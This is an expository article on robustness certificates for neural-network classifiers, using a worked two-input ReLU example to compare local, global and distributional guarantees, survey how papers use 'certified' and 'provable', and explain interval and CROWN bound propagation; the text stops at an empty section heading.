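# Certifying the Robustness of Neural Networks over Input Distributions

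## What a certificate says: fixed input sets, whole domains and distributions

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a proof, or a statistical claim with a stated confidence, that the network satisfies some property on a specified collection of inputs. The property is usually that the network's answer is right, or at least that it stays the same when the input changes slightly. The collection may be a small region around one photograph, every input the network could possibly receive, or the inputs that a probability distribution produces. A property can fail badly on one of these collections even if it holds throughout another.

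### Classifiers, margins and attacks

Most certificates concern classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes a number for each class, the score $s_j(x)$. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin is

$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x),$$

which is positive exactly when the prediction is right, counting ties as errors. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, use a separate difference for each wrong class. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) builds the subtraction into an extra final layer of the network. Either way, a claim about classes becomes a claim that certain numbers are positive, which is the form that proof methods can handle.

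An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one and that the network nevertheless gets wrong. To make "very close" precise, researchers fix a domain $D$ of possible inputs, a norm and a radius $\epsilon$, and consider the perturbation ball

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' \in D : \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

Under the maximum norm, the ball $B_\epsilon(x)$ contains every input whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. With two input dimensions this ball is a square, whereas the Euclidean norm would give a disc. A network is locally robust at $x$ if it predicts the same class throughout $B_\epsilon(x)$. The ball stands in for the set of imperceptible changes to $x$. Raghunathan and colleagues concede that an imperceptible change is hard to define formally, and they use the maximum norm as a common proxy.

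Researchers first judged defences against such examples by attacking them, but later attacks often broke defences that had passed these tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven of them worked by obscuring the gradients that attack programs follow, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. By 2020, researchers tested nearly every new defence with attacks designed specifically against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke all thirteen of the recent defences it examined, using simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. By 2025, later analysis had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *AutoAdvExBench*).

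This record reflects an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues point out: an attacker needs one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A list of failed attacks cannot show that, but a proof covering the whole ball can. Raghunathan and colleagues sought such a proof because they wanted to end the "arms race". Proofs have not solved the practical problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines scale, provable guarantees and practical robustness, and notes that one leading method typically certifies radii smaller than changes a person would fail to notice.

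### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to tell the different kinds of claim apart. Write $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5,$$

with inputs in the square $D = [-1,1] \times [-1,1]$. There are two classes. Class A has score $h_1 + 0.5$, class B has score $h_2$, and A is the correct answer everywhere in the square. A single label for the whole domain is unrealistic, since a network that ignored its input could then be perfect, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

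The square's two diagonals cut it into four triangles of area 1. On each triangle, every hidden unit is either zero or linear, so $m$ is linear there.

| Triangle | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | Margin $m$ | Where $m \le 0$ | Area that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | positive | negative | $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ | nowhere | 0 |
| Left | negative | negative | $0.5$ | nowhere | 0 |
| Right | positive | positive | $2x_2 + 0.5$ | $x_2 \le -1/4$ | 9/32 |
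| Bottom | negative | positive | $x_2 - x_1 + 0.5$ | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1/2$ | 9/16 |

In the right-hand triangle the failing part has corners $(1/4, -1/4)$, $(1, -1/4)$ and $(1, -1)$. It is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 3/4, so its area is 9/32. In the bottom triangle the quantity $x_1 - x_2$ runs from 0 along one edge to 2 at the corner $(1, -1)$. The line $x_1 - x_2 = 1/2$ is parallel to that edge and cuts off a copy of the triangle scaled by 3/4, which has area 9/16. The failures therefore occupy $9/32 + 18/32 = 27/32$ of a square whose area is 4. For an input chosen uniformly at random,

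$$P(m(X) > 0) = 1 - \frac{27}{128} = \frac{101}{128} \approx 0.789.$$

No such exact figure is available for a network of practical size.

### Five forms of guarantee

**(a) Every input in one fixed set.** For a set $S$ chosen in advance, the claim is

$$\forall x \in S: \; m(x) > 0.$$

Usually $S$ is the ball around a single input. For example, the ball of radius 0.4 around $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the square $[0.1, 0.9] \times [0.1, 0.9]$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is positive there, so only two of the four pieces occur. On one, $m = 2x_2 + 0.5$, and on the other, $m = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$. Since $m$ is at least 0.7 on both, the claim is true. It stays true for every radius below 0.75, the radius at which the ball first touches the line $x_2 = -1/4$.

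Many papers prove a slightly different property: that the predicted class does not change, whatever that class is. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) states this property in symbols. In the ball of radius 0.25 around $(0.6, -0.6)$, $m$ never rises above $-0.2$, so the example network is locally robust there even though it misclassifies every point.

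**(b) Balls around $n$ test inputs.** Here the claim is (a) repeated:

$$\forall i \in \{1, \dots, n\} \;\; \forall x \in B_\epsilon(x_i): \; m(x) > 0.$$

The guarantee seldom holds for all $n$ test inputs, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a proof succeeds and the prediction is correct. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could make it misclassify more than 35% of the test examples. Without an attack, it misclassified 4.2%.

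For the small network, take $\epsilon = 0.25$ and four test inputs. The network is correct throughout the balls around $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$. It classifies $(0.5, -0.1)$ correctly with margin 0.3, but the ball around that point reaches down to $x_2 = -0.35$, where the network fails. It misclassifies $(0.6, -0.6)$ itself. Ordinary accuracy on the four inputs is therefore 75%, and certified accuracy is at most 50%. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, saw the specification (the formal statement of what has to be proved) as the main weakness of such results, because it covers only a finite list of examples and their surroundings.

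**(c) Every input in the domain.** The strongest claim is

$$\forall x \in D: \; m(x) > 0.$$

One counterexample refutes it. At $(1, -1)$ the first hidden unit is 0 and the second is 2, so $m = -1.5$.

For most real tasks, nobody can specify correctness over the whole domain, because that requires a correct class for every possible input. The domain of an image classifier is a box of pixel values, and nearly everything in the box looks like static. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) states that its property covers meaningless noise as well as meaningful inputs. Papers on whole domains therefore tend to require only stability, not correctness, under the name "global robustness".

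Stability needs care too. One might require local robustness at every point of $D$, but Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, observe that only a constant classifier can meet that demand. Any other classifier has a boundary between classes, with points on both sides of it arbitrarily close together. The example network outputs A at $(0.5, -0.24)$ and B at $(0.5, -0.26)$. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gets round the obstacle with an extra output that marks a point as one the network cannot certify. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, instead compare scores across pairs of inputs:

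$$\forall x, x' \in D: \; \|x - x'\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |s_j(x) - s_j(x')| < \tau \text{ for every class } j.$$

The example network passes this test. If each input moves by at most $\delta$, then $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each move by at most $2\delta$, so the condition holds for any tolerance $\tau$ above $2\delta$. The network therefore satisfies this whole-domain property but violates the other, and satisfying this one does not establish whether its answers are right.

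**(d) A distributional bound.** If inputs come from a stated distribution, one can ask how often the network succeeds instead of whether it always does:

$$P(m(X) > 0) \ge \eta.$$

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, pose the problem in this form. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a more general one, with a function $g$ that grades each output against the correct label $Y$:

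$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(Y, \text{output on } X)\big] \ge b.$$

When $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the accuracy and the two forms coincide. If $g$ is instead the margin, the expected score of the example network under the uniform distribution is 0.5, because flipping the sign of $x_2$ swaps $h_1$ with $h_2$, so their averages are equal and cancel. This expected score is positive even though the network fails on more than a fifth of the square.

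The value of $\eta$ depends on both the network and the input distribution. Under the uniform distribution on the whole square, the best possible $\eta$ is 101/128. It rises to 1 if the inputs are restricted to the upper half, since every failure lies below $x_2 = -1/4$, and drops to 37/64, about 0.578, if they are restricted to the lower half.

**(e) A distributional bound on robust correctness.** This combines (b) and (d). It bounds the probability that the network classifies the whole ball around a random input correctly:

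$$P\big(\forall x' \in B_\epsilon(X): \; m(x') > 0\big) \ge \eta.$$

Here every point in the ball must receive the label of its centre. Wang and colleagues call the probability that this happens "astuteness", and remark that, unlike accuracy, it cannot be measured directly from data without a way to certify each ball.

The probability in (e) can be computed exactly for the example network. With $\epsilon = 1/4$, an input is unsafe if it lies within 1/4 of the failing region, which is the quadrilateral with corners $(1/4, -1/4)$, $(1, -1/4)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1/2, -1)$. Widening that region by 1/4 in each direction gives the points of the square with $x_2 \le 0$, $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 \ge -3/4$. Their area is $3/2 - 1/32 = 47/32$. The probability is therefore $1 - 47/128 = 81/128$, about 0.633, compared with 0.789 without an adversary.

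*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) offers a guarantee similar to (e) but weaker. It replaces a certificate that takes a lot of computation with a test that takes little, and controls only the test's overall rate of mistakes. Over future inputs, the probability that the test accepts an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped is at most a chosen $\alpha$. This guarantee, which the paper calls marginal as opposed to pointwise, gives no assurance about any particular input. In the paper's experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, $\alpha$ was 5% and the test accepted 56% of the images. If attacked images pass at about the same rate, the bound allows up to 9% of the accepted images to have been accepted wrongly.

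### What follows from what

Claim (c) implies all the others. If the margin is positive on the whole domain, it is positive on every subset, and (d) and (e) hold with $\eta = 1$ for every distribution on $D$. The converse nearly holds at $\eta = 1$. The margin of a ReLU network is continuous, so if it is negative at a point, it is negative in a neighbourhood of that point. If the distribution assigns positive probability to every such neighbourhood, then $\eta = 1$ implies that the margin is never negative, though it can still be zero. This inference fails for any smaller $\eta$. For example, a network can satisfy (d) at 0.789 while being wrong on one large connected region.

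Claim (e) implies (d) with the same $\eta$, because every input belongs to its own ball. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) notes that at radius 0 astuteness is simply accuracy. But (d) implies nothing about (e). Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. At a radius of 0.007, a leading verifier, a program that tries to prove such claims, could certify 54% of 100 test inputs on average, with a standard deviation between networks of 29 percentage points. Networks with nearly identical accuracy therefore differed widely in how much the verifier could certify, though some of that spread may come from the five-minute limit on each proof.

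The step from (a) or (b) to (d) is where readers of certificates most easily go wrong. A proof about a set $S$ does give a distributional bound,

$$P(m(X) > 0) \ge P(X \in S),$$

but only to someone who knows how much probability $S$ carries. The ball of radius 0.4 around $(0.5, 0.5)$ covers 0.64 of an area of 4, so under the uniform distribution it proves that the network is right at least 16% of the time. With more inputs the same reasoning collapses. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a ball of radius 0.1 fills at most $0.2^{784}$ of the domain, roughly $10^{-548}$. Ten thousand such balls fill at most $10^{-544}$. Nor is the uniform distribution the one that matters for handwriting, and for the one that does, nobody knows the probability of any ball.

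Without information of that kind, a finite number of certified balls implies nothing about how the network behaves over a distribution. If the network fails on a region of positive size, the balls must leave that region uncovered. The certificates remain true whether a distribution puts all its weight inside the balls or all of it on the failures. In the example, accuracy is 1 for inputs drawn from the ball around $(0.5, 0.5)$ and 0 for inputs drawn close to $(1, -1)$. Katz and colleagues noted in 2017 that local robustness at the points checked need not carry over to other points.

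Random sampling is the usual remedy, and it adds a premise about where the test inputs came from. Suppose they are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and that nobody used them to train or select the network. If a verifier certifies $k$ of the $n$ inputs as robustly correct, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1 - \psi$ over the draw,

$$P(\text{the whole ball is correct}) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\psi}}.$$

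*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) takes this step for random rather than adversarial perturbations, and adds a factor to account for the perturbations that each single-input guarantee does not cover. The inequality turns the MNIST result of Raghunathan and colleagues into a claim of form (e). With 65% of 10,000 test images certified and $\psi = 0.01$, the correction is 1.6 percentage points, so the network is robustly correct on at least 63.4% of the population. This claim is hard to defend for a deployed system, which rarely receives independent draws from the distribution behind its test set.

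Small test sets provide little information even when the premise holds. Le and Cao split their 100 inputs into halves and checked whether the networks with the most certified inputs in one half also had the most in the other. The correlations were above 0.96 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on a set of images of frost on Mars. The share of inputs certified has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points when measured on 50 inputs. The Mars networks differed by about that much, so chance may explain part of the weak correlation.

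### Sound, complete and vacuous

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property of the kind it handles. In the example the true probability is 0.7890625, so a sound verifier for (d) must never return "proved" when the threshold is $\eta = 0.79$, and a complete one must eventually return "proved" when $\eta = 0.789$.

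Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "not proved" is sound. Completeness takes much more computation, and many practical verifiers lack it. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK* that when an incomplete verifier fails on an input, either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is. Certified accuracy from a sound verifier is therefore a lower bound on the share of test inputs that are robustly correct, and a low figure may be due more to the verifier's looseness than to the network's lack of robustness.

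Statistical procedures satisfy a weaker version of soundness. Li and colleagues call a verification method probabilistic if, on an input that is not robust, it withholds the certificate with at least a set probability, such as 99.9%. This probability is a confidence level over the procedure's own random draws. It is easy to confuse with $\eta$, which describes the network. In "at least 63.4% of inputs, with 99% confidence", 63.4% is the value of $\eta$ and 99% is the confidence level. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would lower the 63.4% for the same network.

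A sound bound can also be vacuous, meaning true but too weak to be informative. For the four test inputs above, with two certified and $\psi = 0.01$, the Hoeffding formula subtracts 0.81 from 0.5. The result is negative, so the bound only shows that the probability is at least 0. Gross and colleagues place vacuous bounds at one end of a scale, where the proof has no content. At the other end is brute force, which runs the network on every possible input to obtain the exact accuracy. This was feasible for their small networks, which pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The average accuracy over the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

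## How papers use "provable", "certified" and "verified"

Titles and abstracts usually describe results with phrases such as "provably robust" or "certified accuracy" rather than formulas, and different papers use these words for different kinds of guarantee. A reader can work out exactly what is guaranteed by asking five questions.

| Question | Answers in use |
|---|---|
| Which inputs? | balls around training or test inputs; the whole domain; random draws from a distribution |
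| Which property? | the class is correct; the class does not change; the scores change little |
| Certain, or with what confidence? | certain; true with, say, 99.9% probability over the method's random draws |
| Which object? | one set of trained weights; a smoothed or abstaining version of the network; whatever a training procedure produces |
| Which arithmetic? | exact real numbers; the rounded numbers a computer works with |

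Many guarantees apply to a second classifier built around the trained network, so readers can easily mistake which classifier has been certified. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a "smoothed classifier", which returns the class that an ordinary network would most probably give to a copy of the input with random noise added. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, and the ordinary network inside it is no more robust than before.

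Other guarantees concern a training procedure. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) aims to train a classifier that treats any two people alike if they differ only in sensitive attributes such as race or gender. Zhang and Sun start with a network that a verifier has shown to be fair, which is relatively easy before the network has learned its task, and prove that their update rule keeps it fair at every step. The claim covers every network the procedure can produce, so they see no need to check the finished weights. But someone who receives only the weights has to trust that the training program followed the rule.

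Most proofs treat weights and inputs as real numbers, but computers use rounded arithmetic. Li and colleagues cite two studies that found some complete verifiers unsound under floating-point arithmetic, in ways that an adversary could exploit. Gross and colleagues add separate steps to their proofs to account for rounding. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the yearly competition for verifiers, in which the organisers checked each reported counterexample by running the network in a standard software package. A counterexample therefore had to work in that package's rounded arithmetic, although a proof may hold only for real numbers.

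### From "provable defenses" to "certified accuracy"

Two groups working at the same time introduced much of the vocabulary. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used "provable", and Raghunathan and colleagues used "certified". Both groups meant that they could compute, for one network and one input, a limit on what any attack within a given radius could achieve. The two words soon became interchangeable. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe certified defences as "provably robust against all attackers in some family". Cohen and colleagues report the same ImageNet figure as "certified" accuracy in their abstract and "provable" accuracy in their introduction.

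The meaning of "certificate" varies more. Raghunathan and colleagues use the word for an upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause, while Wong and Kolter use it for a condition that a computed bound must satisfy. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a certificate is a radius within which the prediction cannot change. Papers on smoothing call this the certified radius. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) defines the certified radius as a lower bound on the robust radius, which is the radius of the largest ball on which the classifier always gives the right class.

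"Certified accuracy" is the most settled of these terms. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it the main measure in its field and reports it next to the share of inputs that a standard suite of attacks failed to break. The true share of robustly correct inputs lies between the two figures.

"Robust accuracy" is much less settled. Brau and colleagues use it for the probability in form (e), which Wang and colleagues call astuteness. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "true robust accuracy" for a similar quantity, calls a lower bound on it "empirical robust accuracy", and then shortens that name to "robust accuracy". But Cohen and colleagues use "empirical" for an upper bound they obtain by attacking a network. Someone who compares "empirical" figures across papers may therefore be comparing a lower bound with an upper bound.

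### Verification and approval

"Verified" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives the standard definition. A property consists of a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and a network satisfies it if every input in the first set produces an output in the second. Verifying the network means automatically proving or disproving that it satisfies the property. The definition also covers properties other than robustness, and it allows no chance of error.

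Machine-learning authors are more permissive, and Li and colleagues count probabilistic methods as verification too. They warn that deterministic and probabilistic certificates have "different semantics", and they benchmark the two separately. However, their leaderboard, which runs to August 2022, ranks both together and marks the probabilistic entries with an asterisk. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the two highest certified accuracies at a radius of 2/255 are 68.2% and 63.8%, both probabilistic. The best deterministic result, in third place, is 60.5%. The 7.7-point gap between first and third place does not show that one network is that much more robust, because the higher figure applies to a smoothed classifier and holds with a stated confidence.

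The verification competition also mixes proofs with probabilistic results. Its rules award 10 points for a correct "property proven" and list no separate outcome for a probabilistic result. One entrant, the tool NNV, included among its methods one built on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works from samples. Its developers chose this method because it scales better to large networks, and they state that its guarantees are only probabilistic.

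"Certification" also has an older meaning, which is an authority's approval of a product, such as an aircraft, for use. Kaulen and colleagues appear to have this sense in mind when they call formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical systems. A robustness certificate could be used as evidence for such an approval, but a network can have a certified accuracy of 94% without any authority having reviewed or approved it.

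### Theorems about methods, results about networks

A paper on certified robustness usually contains a theorem about a method and a number that the method produced for one trained network. The theorem can be called "provable" without qualification. The number measures how much robustness the method certified for that network, and it can be zero.

Gross and colleagues explicitly split their proof into two parts. The first is a general argument that, for any network of the kind they study, a certain program never returns more than the network's true average score. The second is a record of running that program on one network's weights. Proving a lower bound on that network's average score requires both parts.

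Wong and Kolter's theorem holds for any ReLU network, however it was trained, but the share of images it certifies depends heavily on the training. In their experiments, it certified no images at radius 0.1 for an MNIST network with ordinary training, which misclassified 1.07% of the test images. When they trained a network specifically to obtain certificates, only 5.82% of the images remained uncertified. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection with pictures of clothes, such training still left 34.53% uncertified and raised the ordinary error from 9.36% to 21.73%.

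"Provably robust" in a title usually means that a stated share of test inputs have robustness certificates at a small radius. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) is typical. Its main results are tables of certified accuracy at each radius on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Taken literally, the phrase would mean robustness at every input, which only a constant classifier can achieve.

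"Provable" can also refer to properties other than the robustness of a predicted class. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which has "provable guarantees" in its subtitle, is about finding circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. In one experiment, a verifier had to prove that each circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's throughout a neighbourhood of the chosen inputs. All 100 circuits found this way passed, while circuits of comparable size that the researchers had checked only on sampled inputs passed much less often. The guarantee is that the circuit approximately matches the network near those inputs, so a circuit that reproduces the network's mistakes can still satisfy it.

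### Senses of "global"

In the formal-methods literature, a "global" property covers every input. Boetius and Leue express such properties as hyperproperties, which relate the network's outputs on several inputs. A single misclassified point in the ball is a counterexample to local robustness, because the input at the centre determines the correct output. Global robustness has no such reference point, so a counterexample is a pair of nearby inputs with incompatible outputs. Zhang and Sun use "global" in the same sense for fairness. Their requirement is easier to meet than a requirement that predictions be the same for every input, because it compares only inputs that differ solely in the sensitive attributes. Any classifier that ignores those attributes meets it, even if its predictions vary with all the others.

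Gross and colleagues call for proofs that "certify *global* robustness", but their theorems bound a model's score over a distribution of inputs. In their experiments, the score is accuracy and the inputs are uniformly random.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use the word for a statistical claim, in which a hypothesis test on sampled data bounds how often a model fails under perturbation. They use sampling because exhaustive checking is infeasible. By their count, even an MNIST image can have more than $10^{200}$ neighbours. They also object that earlier probabilistic guarantees nest one probability inside another. These guarantees bound the chance that the proportion of bad neighbours exceeds a tolerance, so the user has to justify two thresholds.

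The two-input network does not classify every input correctly, and its average accuracy under the uniform distribution is 78.9%. If someone without access to the weights drew 1,000 uniform inputs and found that the network classified 789 correctly, they could use Hoeffding's inequality to claim with 99% confidence that its accuracy is at least 73.7%.

Brau and colleagues use another sense when they call a classifier "(globally) certifiable". They mean that their formula returns a radius at any input, though the radius can be arbitrarily small near the boundary between two classes.

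### Three headline claims in full

Wong and Kolter write in their abstract that their MNIST classifier "provably has less than 5.8% test error for any adversarial attack" smaller than 0.1 in the maximum norm. In full:

> For 94.18% of the MNIST test images, this trained network gives the correct digit on every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The claim is certain if the arithmetic is exact.

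The abstract rounds the figure down slightly, since 582 of the 10,000 test images (5.82%) have no certificate. That share is an upper bound on the error under attack. The network misclassifies 180 images without any attack, and the strongest attack that Wong and Kolter tried raised the number to 411. They had neither a certificate nor a successful attack for the other 171 of the 582. Their claim covers only the test set.

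Cohen and colleagues' abstract reports "a certified top-1 accuracy of 49%" on ImageNet under perturbations with Euclidean norm below 0.5. At that size an attacker could change 1,000 pixel values by about 4 steps each on the usual scale of 255. In full:

A sampling procedure returned the correct class and a radius of at least 0.5 for about 49% of 500 ImageNet test images. On each image, the procedure had at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed classifier's prediction varies.

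It is clear from the abstract that the method builds a new classifier. The number of images and the 0.1% error rate appear only in the account of the experiments, where Cohen and colleagues call the figure "approximate" certified accuracy. The error rate hardly matters, since over 500 images it allows for at most half a false certificate on average. The small number of images matters more, because extending the result to ImageNet images in general with 99% confidence would mean subtracting about 7 percentage points, using Hoeffding's inequality. The corrected figure would still be slightly too high, because for each radius Cohen and colleagues report whichever noise level did best on these same images.

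The 2026 abstract, by Brau and colleagues, contains no figure for accuracy. It describes networks that yield "robustness certificates at the cost of a single forward pass", meaning one ordinary run of the network. The claim rests on the Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much faster the scores can change than the input does. In full:

If a network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant $L$ under the Euclidean norm, then at every input, any perturbation smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ leaves the predicted class unchanged, where $m$ is the gap between the two highest scores at that input. This is certain if the arithmetic is exact.

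This is a theorem about a whole family of networks. It guarantees that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues point out. It also doesn't guarantee that the radius is large enough to be useful. Once $L$ is known, each input needs only a single run, but nearly all the difficulty is in building a network for which $L$ is both known and small.

The two-input network has $L = \sqrt{2}$, so the formula gives a certified radius of half the absolute value of the margin. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the margin is 1.5 and the certified radius is 0.75, which equals the distance to the nearest failure. At $(-0.5, 0)$ the certified radius is 0.25, although the nearest failure is about 0.71 away.

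### Whether the shorthand does harm

Loose usage can be defended on the grounds that the full statements don't fit in a title, specialists know the conventions, and the paper supplies the definitions. This defence largely holds. Wong and Kolter first describe their guarantees informally, then state them formally in two corollaries. *Cascading Robustness Verification* defines its precise term before shortening it. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently, and then define all three. A specialist loses nothing from the shorthand when comparing certified accuracies at the same radius, on the same dataset and with the same kind of guarantee.

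Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that "certified" suggests security to the people who deploy a model, who may then decide that they need no other protection. They think today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) views the same guarantees more favourably. It argues that resistance to small perturbations is a minimal requirement for safety-critical use, and that certification settles the contest between attackers and defenders over those perturbations. The two positions are compatible, since a minimal requirement can be worth proving even if it is far from sufficient.

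Cullen and colleagues' main technical point is that adversarial examples can also be certified. For example, the two-input network classifies $(0.6, -0.2)$ correctly. If an attacker moves that input by 0.4, to $(0.6, -0.6)$, the network outputs the wrong class, and the formula certifies that output within a radius of 0.35.

This seems to contradict Wong and Kolter's claim, in their abstract, that their approach will "detect all adversarial examples" among new inputs, but "all" refers only to perturbations of at most a chosen radius $\epsilon$, applied to inputs that the network classifies correctly. Their method flags every input that lacks a certificate at that radius. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, such a detector would flag $(0.6, -0.6)$, because the certificate there reaches only 0.35. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, it would not flag the input, and the guarantee would still be true, because it doesn't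 cover an attack of size 0.4.

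## Certifying a fixed input set by bounding the network's outputs

A network is right on every input in a set $S$ if its minimum margin on $S$ is positive. Finding that minimum exactly can take a very long time, so most verifiers compute a provable lower bound on it instead. A positive bound certifies the network on $S$, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the minimum itself may still be positive.

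These methods are easiest to apply when $S$ is a box, with a lower and upper limit on each input. A perturbation ball in the maximum norm is a box, but boxes can also describe other sets of inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called safeNLP, in which a language model turns each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates. The verifier has to certify the smallest box that contains a group of rewordings of one sentence. In another benchmark, ACAS Xu, the networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and each box covers a range of flight states.

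### Intervals

Bound propagation computes limits on each layer's values from limits on the layer before. Its simplest form, interval propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit for every neuron. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $\delta$. A linear layer $Wx + b$ sends that box into another one, with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad \delta' = |W|\,\delta,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the entries of $W$. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the interval after the ReLU. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

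For the two-input network and the ball of radius 0.4 around $(0.5, 0.5)$, the centre is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and both half-widths are 0.4. Write $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ for the values that enter the two ReLUs. The new centre is $(1, 0)$ and both half-widths are 0.8, so $z_1$ lies in $[0.2, 1.8]$ and $z_2$ in $[-0.8, 0.8]$. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ lies in $[0.2, 1.8]$ and $h_2$ in $[0, 0.8]$, which gives

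$$m = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.2 - 0.8 + 0.5 = -0.1.$$

The proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.7. Intervals don't record which input produced which value. In this ball $h_1$ equals 0.2 only at $(0.1, 0.1)$, and $h_2$ equals 0.8 only at $(0.9, 0.1)$. No single input produces both values, but the calculation combines them. In a deep network such errors can build up from layer to layer.

### Straight lines in place of ReLU

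A tighter method keeps each neuron's bounds as functions of the inputs. The obstacle is ReLU, which is not linear. A neuron is stable on a box if the value entering its ReLU cannot change sign there, and then the ReLU is either zero or does nothing. For an unstable neuron, whose incoming value $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, one can trap the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

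CROWN, a method from 2018, starts at the margin and works backwards through the layers. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is negative and with its lower line if the coefficient is positive, so the result never exceeds the true margin. Once only the inputs remain, the bound has the form $m(x) \ge a \cdot x + c$. Its minimum over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ is $a \cdot x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|$.

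In the running example $z_1$ is always positive, so $h_1 = z_1$ exactly. Only $h_2$ needs a line. With $l = -0.8$ and $u = 0.8$ the upper line is $0.5 z_2 + 0.4$, and

$$m \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2) - 0.4 + 0.5 \;=\; 0.5 x_1 + 1.5 x_2 + 0.1.$$

The smallest value on the ball is 0.3, at $(0.1, 0.1)$, which is a certificate. This value is below 0.7 because the upper line gives $h_2$ the value 0.4 at that corner, while the true value is 0.

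The lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since each gives a valid bound. The choice matters once $z_1$ can also be negative. At radius 0.7 the ball, cut off at the edge of the domain, is $[-0.2, 1] \times [-0.2, 1]$, and both neurons are unstable. The lower bound on the margin is $-0.5$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $-0.7$ with $\alpha = 0$. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.5$, gives $-0.3$, which is still too low to certify the ball. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

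### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

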